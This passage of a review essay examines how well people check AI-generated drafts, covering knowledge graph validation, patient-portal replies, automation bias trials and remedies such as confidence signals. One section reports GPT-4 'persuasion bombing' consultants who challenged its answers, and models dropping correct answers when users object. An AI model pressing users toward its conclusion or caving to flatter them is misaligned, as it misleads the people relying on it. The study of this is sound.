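People have less to check if a model filters the statements and passes on only the doubtful ones. Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, tried this on the Computer Science Knowledge Graph. This graph, which software built from 6.7 million publications, contains 41 million statements such as "text classification – includes – text processing". The researchers tested nine ways of checking new statements on a set of about 3,600 statements. Three used only people, three used only language models, and three combined them.

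The table compares the software's existing automatic check with two of the alternatives. The recall figures are approximate and follow from the other two columns.

| Method | Precision | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing automatic check | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Language model added | 87% | 72% | 61% |
| People decide when the automatic methods disagree | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Adding the language model cut the share of false statements among those accepted from 25% to 13%, but it also rejected many true ones. When people decided the disputed statements, recall rose above its original level, presumably because they restored true statements that the existing check had rejected. This combination had the highest F1 of all nine methods, including those that relied on people alone, and required little human work.

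The best choice depends on how the graph will be used. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a false statement about a drug could do far more harm than a missing statement about text classification. Out of every 1,000 accepted statements, about 130 would be false with the language model alone and about 200 with the combined method. In the combined method, nobody checks a statement if the automatic methods agree that it is true. A curator who prefers gaps to errors should therefore use the language model's stricter filter or have people check the accepted statements as well.

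### Suggestions beside a form

*AI-Assisted Knowledge Graph Metadata Curation* (Mohammadi, Elghafari and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller task, filling in a form that describes a database. The form has 33 fields, including the title, licence, creators and languages. GPT-4o mini used a document about the database to suggest an answer for each field, which the user could accept or reject.

Twelve volunteers described three databases, using a different tool for each: the form with suggestions, the same form without them, and a text editor in which they had to write in a formal language. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of tools with databases, then used software to compare the answers with a reference list. The software applied the same rules to every answer, so it served much the same purpose as a blinded judge.

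Nine volunteers submitted usable answers with all three tools. Their answers were more precise with suggestions than with the plain form (p = 0.005) and had much higher recall (p < 0.001). They also completed more entries per minute. Recall was also much higher with suggestions than with the text editor, but the difference in precision could have been due to chance (p = 0.083). The plain form is the fairer comparison, since most participants had little experience with the text editor's language.

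Before anyone edited them, the model's suggestions exactly matched between 62.5% and 75% of the reference entries, depending on the database. Most of the shortfall was again omission, with an average of 49 entries missing and 15.5 not matching across the three databases. Some of the mismatched entries may have been right but worded differently. The model left four kinds of entry blank for every database, even though the answers were in the document.

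The test favoured the model because the researchers had used ChatGPT to write each document and had made sure that it contained the information the form required. In ordinary use, the answers would be scattered over project pages and technical files, and some would not exist. One participant expected that, because the suggestions were so good, people would check them less and less carefully until they let a mistake pass. This describes automation complacency, which a single session with one database is unlikely to reveal.

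### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors and nurses in many US health systems answer patients' written questions through an online portal, and some now receive a model's draft for each reply. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) studied such drafts in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using data from a rural hospital system. Dartmouth's account of the work, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reports that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. It also describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, but most of those were used to train models, and the tests used three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

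The researchers had a trained model compare each draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply that a clinician had written, and count what the clinician would have to add and delete. The best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43%. To turn its draft into her own reply, a clinician would have to delete about four fifths of it and add more than half of her content. From precision and recall together, the researchers estimated that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%, but they did not time anyone editing a draft.

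Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if the doctor changes less than 30% of it. By that standard, the best models were still far from useful. But the researchers' estimate of the editing needed is probably too high, because a draft can differ from a clinician's reply and still be good enough to send. When they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it reduced the estimated editing by only 24%, slightly less than the best models did.

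The drafts did have one fault beyond style, which was that they tended to give an assessment without asking about symptoms. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas three smaller models, used without special instructions, did so in 2%. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of their replies, against 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and felt constantly sick. The draft told her that the medicine might require a change of diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

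Researchers have measured working time in live systems, though with GPT-4, a much older model. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 trial by Tai-Seale and others that covered 10,679 replies. Doctors with access to drafts spent significantly more time reading and no less time replying, and they wrote significantly longer replies. In another 2024 study, by Garcia and others, 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. Their reading and writing times did not change, but they reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload.

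Low use may explain part of this. A clinician who reads every draft but uses only one in five gains nothing from reading the other four. In a third study, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts at first and 35.8% later, but sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. Users' impressions of speed are also unreliable. In a survey at another health system, more than 90% of nurses believed the drafts made them more efficient, but nobody had timed their work.

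There is much less evidence that drafts lead to better replies than that they save time. Hu and colleagues describe one small test in which 13 eye specialists graded answers to 21 questions about the retina. Answers that combined an expert's work with GPT-4's scored highest for overall quality, ahead of the expert's alone, and the experts reported that they saved time. The result is encouraging, but a test with 21 invented questions can't show how a tired doctor would handle a hundred real ones. Skimming the drafts to save time would be dangerous, because in a test with invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

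### Narrow questions and sources at hand

A reviewer can check a table entry more easily than a letter because she knows what would make the entry right. Gartlehner says his team defined every item before asking Claude for it, even specifying that an author's surname must start with a capital letter. *EviStreams* (2026), a study of extraction from four collections of clinical papers, found that the way people specified the task affected quality far more than the choice of model did. Changing the model or the software around it changed F1 by only a few points and did not always raise it.

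*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, when asked to extract a whole table of results from one cancer trial in a single step, got only 55.6% of the survival figures right and omitted two of the twelve rows. The same model filled in the table correctly as part of a system that divides up the work and gives the model only the passages relevant to each cell. This shows how much the set-up can matter, but the researchers built the system themselves and the example covers only one trial, so it doesn't establish the usual size of the effect.

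The reviewer also needs a source that contains the answer. In the six reviews she had the article, and in the form study she had the document. A doctor replying to a patient has the medical record, but she could not have found the question about pregnancy by comparing the draft with the record. She had to think about the patient as if there were no draft, and a draft saves much less work when the reviewer has to do that. A source that omits the point can also mislead a reviewer. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 5.2% of the model's answers were completely false, and these were more common when the article did not report the item. The reviewer then has to confirm that a number appears nowhere in the article, which takes longer than finding one that does.

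Training probably helps as well, but the evidence for this is weaker. The people who checked Claude's tables worked in evidence synthesis, and Tsaneva and colleagues wanted experts to settle the disputed statements. But most volunteers in the form study had low or moderate expertise, and they still produced better descriptions with the model's suggestions than without. The form included an explanation of each field and rejected answers in the wrong format, which may have made up for some of the missing training. None of these studies compared trained and untrained reviewers on the same drafts, so it is unclear how much expertise a reviewer needs when the question is narrow and she has the source in front of her.

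## How often do reviewers let a model's errors pass, and why?

To measure a reviewer's miss rate, most researchers plant errors in a set of drafts and count how many survive the review.

### Four wrong drafts among eighteen

In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a serious error. One misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

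In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. The average physician missed two thirds of them, and only one physician corrected all four. With only 20 participants, these estimates are rough. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

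Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each wrong draft without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians per draft must have changed something and still left the error in. A hospital that used edits to measure checking would have counted these physicians as careful.

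The simulation had no comparison group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts, so the drafts may not have caused all of the misses. A doctor who hadn't kept up with the vaccination guidance would have given outdated advice anyway. Gaps in knowledge are a less plausible explanation for the missed ketoacidosis, which only five of the 20 physicians flagged. One hopes that more than a quarter of primary care doctors would recognise it when answering the message themselves, but the experiment didn't test this.

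Clinicians also seem choosier about drafts at work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts they received. In the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians needed to edit almost every draft before sending it. Fewer errors probably reach real patients than the simulation suggests, because clinicians discard most drafts. But the physicians who edited a wrong draft and still sent the error show that editing doesn't always remove errors.

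### Bad advice for doctors trained in AI

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on language models. The course included critical evaluation of the models' output, which should have made the doctors harder to mislead. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

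The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the plan registered before the trial, lists what doctors would earn points for: plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their first choice, and the next steps they proposed. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to marked the answers.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis alone.

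These averages understate the harm from the flawed advice because they include three cases on which both groups received unaltered advice. If the flawed advice did not lower scores on those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably even larger among doctors who saw a flawed recommendation.

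The trial shows that flawed advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. It included no untrained doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. Every group used GPT-4o, so it is also unclear whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

### Ten tables of emissions

The largest experiment used a duller task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. This is the labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite for the effect of extra effort. Each screen showed a table from a company's report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant marked the statement as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.)

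The researchers wrote the statements without using AI, and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made with similar tables. Each participant saw ten tables, and only the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure.

Participants judged about two thirds of the seven correctly. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have got 57%, so this is not an impressive result, but the average conceals large differences between kinds of error:

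| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented, such as two confused digits | 82% | 18% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% | about 23% |
| Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | 69% |

Participants could find the first two kinds by comparing the figure with the table. For the third, they had to understand the rules, which were printed at the bottom of every screen.

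The same lack of understanding produced false overrides. One table, from BlackBerry, came with a correct figure, but participants had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways to see that it was correct. Only 21% judged it correctly.

The same reviewers can therefore miss few errors of one kind and many of another. Physicians often missed a misspelt medicine, while online workers caught 82% of the misspelt figures. The most likely reason is that the workers had one figure to check and the table in front of them, whereas the physicians had a whole letter to approve and nobody had asked them about the spelling of the medicine.

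### Errors that nobody planted

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the actual errors of a working system, though it was an image model that counts cells, not a language model. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with the system's estimate in view. In both rounds they had limited time for half of the images.

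The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the system switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. Overall, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the system than without it.

The 7% and the two thirds measure different things. The physicians' figure is a share of the errors, whereas Rosbach and colleagues divided by all the estimates, including those for which the system was right and could not have misled anyone. Suppose the system was wrong about five of the 20 images, and the experts, working alone, had been right about four of those five. The system could then have misled them on only 20% of the estimates, and 7% of the total would be about a third of those. However, some experts would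 have changed their minds after two weeks without any help, and no group repeated the task alone to show how many.

*Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested definitions that language models wrote for scientific ontologies. Expert evaluators found the definitions acceptable but scored them below human-written ones. The evaluators who were most confident in their knowledge of a subject were better at seeing flaws in the models' definitions. The study doesn't give a miss rate, but its result supports the Cell Ontology's insistence on expert review.

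### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. A reviewer who starts from a draft has an anchor before she forms her own view. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people rely on AI more if they see its recommendation before forming a hypothesis.

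*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly suggestions can sway reviewers. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

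| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even when the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose a different category about a fifth of the time. So they were using their own judgement, but the suggestion had evidently influenced it.

Rosbach and colleagues could measure that influence more precisely because they had each expert's earlier estimate. The system's prediction had nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and its weight grew under time pressure. Equal weighting is sensible when two equally good judges make independent estimates, and research on advice suggests that people usually move too little, only about 30% of the way toward the advice. But an expert makes a mistake when she gives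 a bad prediction the same weight as a good one because she can't tell them apart.

Anchoring on a single suggestion differs from forming a lasting impression of the system. Beck and colleagues tested for a lasting impression by making the first three suggested figures either all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reviewers will adjust their vigilance to a model's recent performance.

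A shared draft also weakens a common safeguard, the second reviewer. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people make more systematic errors when they correct a machine's labels than when they label data without machine labels, where their errors are fairly random. Two curators who start from the same wrong sentence can both accept it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. SSKG Hub's experts reviewed statements independently of one another, but they all started from Qwen-Max's draft.

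### The cost of checking

Accepting a proposal usually takes one click, while rejecting it means writing something better. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by requiring half of their participants to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The other half only had to mark it. Participants who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures and let more errors pass.

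But people who had to supply the right value when they objected also made fewer false overrides, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In an analysis that accounted for age, attitudes and other differences, accuracy was about the same in both groups. The extra work made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the objection was justified. They may have made fewer false overrides partly because some of them looked for the right value and found that it was the one on the screen.

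A curator of drug doses should still worry about this result, because a missed error may do more harm than an unnecessary correction, though someone curating Wikipedia links might find it an acceptable trade-off.

The experiment varied the effort of acting on an error but not the effort of finding one, which is much greater for an editor who has to track down a dissertation. The evidence about finding errors is less direct. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend more on AI as the number of variables in a task rises. When they must search through text or images, tired users may look only at what the system has highlighted, which is how omission errors arise.

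Checking also takes time. The experts in the pathology experiment relied more on the system when they had to hurry. Hurrying didn't make them switch from right to wrong more often, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth. In New York, the software saved clinicians some writing but gave them more to read, because it drafted replies to every message, including the 80% they never answered.

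Time spent is a weak sign of care. In the emissions task, the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Slower participants caught more errors once Beck and colleagues controlled for other differences, but these participants also changed more correct figures.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in an experiment resembling baggage screening (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). Observers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

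Biro and colleagues suspect that their physicians may likewise have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Their experiment couldn't test this, since every physician saw the same four errors among the same 18 drafts. The idea agrees with older research in which people were more complacent when a system was more reliable, though those experiments mostly tested people monitoring automation in simulated flight tasks.

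Some of this decline is a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose a curator takes five minutes to check a statement. If one statement in five is false, she finds an error every 25 minutes on average. If one in a hundred is false, she finds one every eight hours or more. Few employers would pay for that, and few people could stay attentive that long. As the model improves, each check is less likely to find an error, and the errors that remain may be more likely to get through. The number that reach readers can still fall if the model improves faster than the reviewers lose attention.

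### Trust in a well-written draft

It is unclear how much fluent prose contributes to the problem. Testing this would require giving reviewers the same errors in polished and clumsy sentences and comparing the miss rates. Sarah Preum, who worked on the Dartmouth study of drafted replies, described the danger well when she told Patient Care Online that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". However, her team measured how much editing the drafts needed, not whether readers believed them.

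The evidence about trust in AI generally is better. Some participants in the emissions experiment had completed a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably let more errors pass and were less accurate, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics made more false overrides but did better overall. This doesn't prove that scepticism improves checking, because sceptics may differ in other ways, and only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey, which asked about AI in general. Scepticism might also have made people less accurate if most of the figures had been right.

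Almost all of the 20 physicians in Biro's simulation sent at least one dangerous or misleading reply. Afterward, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. They had no way of knowing about the errors they had missed. A missed error doesn't lower a reviewer's opinion of the model, so she will come to think the model is more reliable than it is.

Ziadeh and Knoche describe another source of misplaced trust, which they call customisation bias. People who have some control over a system may trust its output too much because they think it reflects their own knowledge. For example, an editor might spend twenty minutes writing detailed instructions for a biography. The draft follows her outline and uses her notes, so it feels like her own work, and she may forget that the model added the dissertation title.

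### When the model argues back

A reviewer who doubts a sentence may ask the model about it, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did.

Randazzo and colleagues, in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), studied management consultants at Boston Consulting Group who were using GPT-4 to solve a business problem. Some tried to validate its answers by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing. GPT-4 often responded by arguing more strongly for its conclusion. It might apologise, present more data, and then give much the same recommendation with a longer argument. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

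When a reviewer challenges a model's output, the model responds with more text, which addresses her particular doubt and also needs checking. A more conscientious reviewer asks more questions, so she sees more of this text. If she treats it as further evidence, trying to verify the output may leave her more confident in an error than before.

The study describes this pattern well, but it doesn't establish how many errors the consultants would have caught if GPT-4 had answered more neutrally. GPT-4 is also now an old model. Models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objects. In either case, the reviewer learns little from the reply about whether the sentence is true, and she is better off checking a source.

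### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but still judges the result.

In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. Compared with working without a chatbot, people's accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it misled them. Time pressure changed the scores, and so did combining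 payment for correct answers with feedback, but neither removed the pattern.

If those two effects held everywhere, a chatbot would improve people's average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. Surrender can therefore work well for someone who wants a good average, but it is a poor strategy for a curator, whose job is to catch the model's errors. Puzzles with nothing at stake may exaggerate the problem, since a person has more reason to think hard about a patient than about a riddle. But when Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy, it made no clear difference to their checking. The bonus was only £0.75, though, and most participants may have been trying hard already.

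*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers also said their effort had shifted from producing material to verifying and combining it, work that suffers if they think less critically. These findings are self-reported, and someone who has stopped scrutinising a model's drafts may be a poor judge of their own thinking.

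### Losing the ability to judge

A curator can object to a draft only if she still knows enough to see what is wrong with it. People who leave a task to software may lose some of that ability, and the best-known evidence that this can happen quickly comes from colonoscopy.

Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% after.

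The drop is worrying, but the study was observational. The two periods involved different patients, and something else at the centres may have changed, such as the doctors' workload. The study also concerned the visual skill of noticing a growth, which may fade faster than a pharmacist's knowledge of doses or a lawyer's ability to read a case.

Checking drafts might even preserve some skills, since a pharmacist who looks up every dose sees the right answer many times a day. One who only approves doses gets no such practice, but to an employer both will look like they are doing the same job until the model makes a mistake or stops working. New staff may never learn to write the definitions or briefs they are supposed to judge. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people who had worked with AI were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone.

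### Are experts harder to mislead in their own work?

Ziadeh and Knoche offer a more hopeful reading of the evidence. They surveyed studies of AI that explains its recommendations and tried to work out why some had found automation bias and others hadn't. By their count nine had and four hadn't, although the groups they go on to describe add up to ten and four:

- In five of the studies that found the bias, the participants were paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.
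- In two, the participants had relevant expertise but did something outside their normal work, such as labelling medical articles by topic.
- In three, experts did a task like their own, and the evidence for bias was much weaker.
- All four studies without the bias had experts doing a task like their own.

Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the bias may come from participants who have no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly. If so, experiments with online workers exaggerate the bias that would occur in a hospital or a law firm.

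This warning is useful, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. About fourteen studies is a small number to divide into four groups, and many of those that found the bias also involved predictions about the future, which are harder to check than statements about the present. The effort explanation doesn't fit Beck's online workers well, since they spent longer on the task than the researchers expected and some wrote in to say how interesting they found it.

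The more serious difficulty is that some of the largest effects come from experts working in their own field. Even very experienced radiologists, who read mammograms for a living, got more than half of them wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Biro's physicians answer patients' messages every day. They might have taken more care with real patients, but that wouldn't explain why other studies found no bias in doctors, if those doctors were also working on invented cases.

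Experience seems to help. When the suggestion was wrong, experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones. Pathologists relied less on the system if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their own unaided estimates. Experience probably helps when it gives the expert her own answer to compare with the model's. A pharmacist who has dispensed an antibiotic for years will notice a dose that is ten times too high, but with a new drug she is in nearly the same position as a beginner, except that she knows where to look up the dose.

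### How realistic are planted errors?

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most real use. Planted errors affected 22% of the drafts in Biro's simulation, 24% of the mammograms and half of the cases for the doctors who got flawed advice in Pakistan. By comparison, Claude got about 4% of the items wrong in Gartlehner's small test on ten drug trials. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the experiments understate the miss rate in ordinary use. They also overstate the total number of errors that get through, because ordinary use has fewer errors to miss.

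Researchers also choose what kind of error to plant, and this choice largely determines the result. Suppose an older model makes 80 slips with digits and 20 errors of understanding. At the miss rates from the emissions experiment, reviewers would let through about 14 of each, or 28% of the total. Suppose a newer model makes only 10 slips and 15 errors of understanding. Reviewers would let through about 12 errors instead of 28, but their miss rate would rise to 49%. The review would look worse even though the text contained fewer errors and the reviewers were just as good at finding each kind.

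It is hard to say whether invented errors are easier to find than real ones, but there are two reasons they might be. A researcher who needs an error to be undeniable may make it cruder than anything a current model would write. The researcher may also plant it in an easy case that an attentive person would get right, whereas models tend to go wrong on hard questions, where the reviewer is also likely to be unsure. Beck and colleagues reduced the problem by copying errors that models had made. Rosbach and colleagues avoided it by using a working system, but they could not control how many errors there were.

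Researchers still need to plant errors when they use newer models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested a remedy for automation bias, used six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and inserted errors into three of them. If the researchers had waited for the model to make its own errors, they might have needed many more cases or doctors.

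A hospital could avoid most of these difficulties by using its own records. It would keep both the model's drafts and the replies that doctors sent, and have other doctors check a random sample of the drafts against the patients' files before reading the replies. If they found 50 errors in 1,000 drafts and 20 of those errors remained in the replies, the miss rate would be 40%. That rate would be based on errors the model actually made, at the frequency it made them. The work would be slow and the checking doctors would miss some errors too, but finding errors would be their only task, and they would not have patients waiting.

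## What makes reviewers catch more errors?

A remedy can lower the miss rate simply by making reviewers suspicious of everything. They then reject more true statements as well as more false ones, as the sceptics in the emissions experiment did. Judging a remedy therefore requires the miss rate, the number of false overrides and the time spent, but few experiments report all three.

### Warnings tied to the case

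A warning about a particular draft gives a reviewer a reason to check it more closely than others, unlike a general warning that models make mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which showing a model's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice, made them deliberate more and reduced their over-reliance.

The most relevant test is a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in the June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 doctors with training in language models worked through six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could choose to consult. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard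 medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each case.

According to the trial's registered plan, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% |
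| Green | 100%, shown with a standard warning |

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. In the earlier trial of 44 doctors, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14.0 points across all six cases, so the warnings may have recovered roughly half of such a loss. But the confidence interval includes both a trivial gain and almost complete recovery.

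The score also doesn't measure how often doctors missed errors in the advice. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial records, lists 18 points for the best first-choice diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable one, and at most 1 for each of the other correct items. A doctor could score well without noticing that the advice was wrong, for example by never opening it.

The trial gave doctors both warnings or neither, so it is unclear which of the two helped. Displaying a model's test accuracy takes almost no extra work, while the traffic light requires three more models to assess every recommendation.

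A green light on a wrong recommendation could do harm, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking. The researchers planned to compare the warnings' effect by colour, but their summary of the results gives only the overall difference. A comparison by colour might still reveal little about false green lights, since a crude inserted error would probably have turned the light red or orange. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes and would presumably miss many of them. Vardi and Sedoc also found that a model's stated confidence is weak evidence that it is right.

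An experiment with models as reviewers suggests that false reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code, each accompanied by notes from an analysis program. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false notes that a necessary safety check was present lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

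Doctors may respond differently, but for them too, only a red light prompts a search for something. Removing the green light would only partly solve the problem. Reviewers might treat the absence of a red light as approval, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not flag.

### Accountable for what?

Holding reviewers accountable takes little effort, and the courts rely on it, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In the pilot study in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect, though people who felt accountable checked more. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability in two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, but they too reported results for those who felt accountable.

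In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites a later experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), as evidence that accountability improves performance. Participants made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The results may differ from those of the earlier experiment because professional pilots already feel accountable for a flight, whether or not a researcher tells them so, while people in a laboratory need a reason to care.

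How many errors reviewers catch probably depends as much on what they are held accountable for as on whether they are held accountable at all. An employer who counts approved drafts per hour makes them accountable for speed. One who punishes them only for missed errors gives them a reason to reject anything doubtful, including true statements. Employers would do better to recheck a random sample of each reviewer's decisions, both acceptances and changes, and ask which sources the reviewer consulted. Reviewers would then expect to be asked how they checked a draft, even when it was correct.

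There seems to be no comparable experiment on people reviewing a language model's drafts. Beck and colleagues came closest when they offered a small bonus for accuracy, which made no clear difference.

### Answering before seeing the draft

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. In the simplest version, a reviewer gives her own answer before seeing the model's, which is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when they also saw the model's explanation first.

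Liu and Gao cite evidence that deciding before seeing the advice reduces over-reliance. The best-known experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, did not involve a language model. Participants relied less on wrong advice with cognitive forcing, such as having to decide first, than with simple explanations. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that chose its software by user satisfaction might reject the version that made its doctors most careful.

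The other drawback is time. If a pharmacist needs 30 seconds to decide on a dose before seeing the model's figure, 200 doses take an extra 100 minutes. She could reserve the step for dangerous drugs, or for patients whose kidney disease changes the usual dose.

Having reviewers answer before they see the model's answer helps only if they know enough to form their own. A pharmacist usually has a rough idea of the right dose, but an encyclopedia editor who has never seen Adam Kalai's dissertation has no idea what its title is. Asking her to guess would waste her time, and she might end up defending a wrong guess of her own.

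Before seeing a model's draft, a doctor could also note just the one or two points that any good reply must contain, instead of writing a whole letter. For the 32-year-old woman with constant nausea, a doctor who first wrote "could she be pregnant?" would notice that the question was missing from the draft. Few other remedies address such omissions, because most direct the reviewer's attention to what the draft already contains.

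Reviewers who answer first can still be swayed by a wrong suggestion. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment made their own estimates before seeing the system's predictions, which still influenced them. It might help to show reviewers both answers side by side and require them to check the source whenever the two differ. At present, they often just move their answer part of the way towards the model's.

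### Explanations and linked sources

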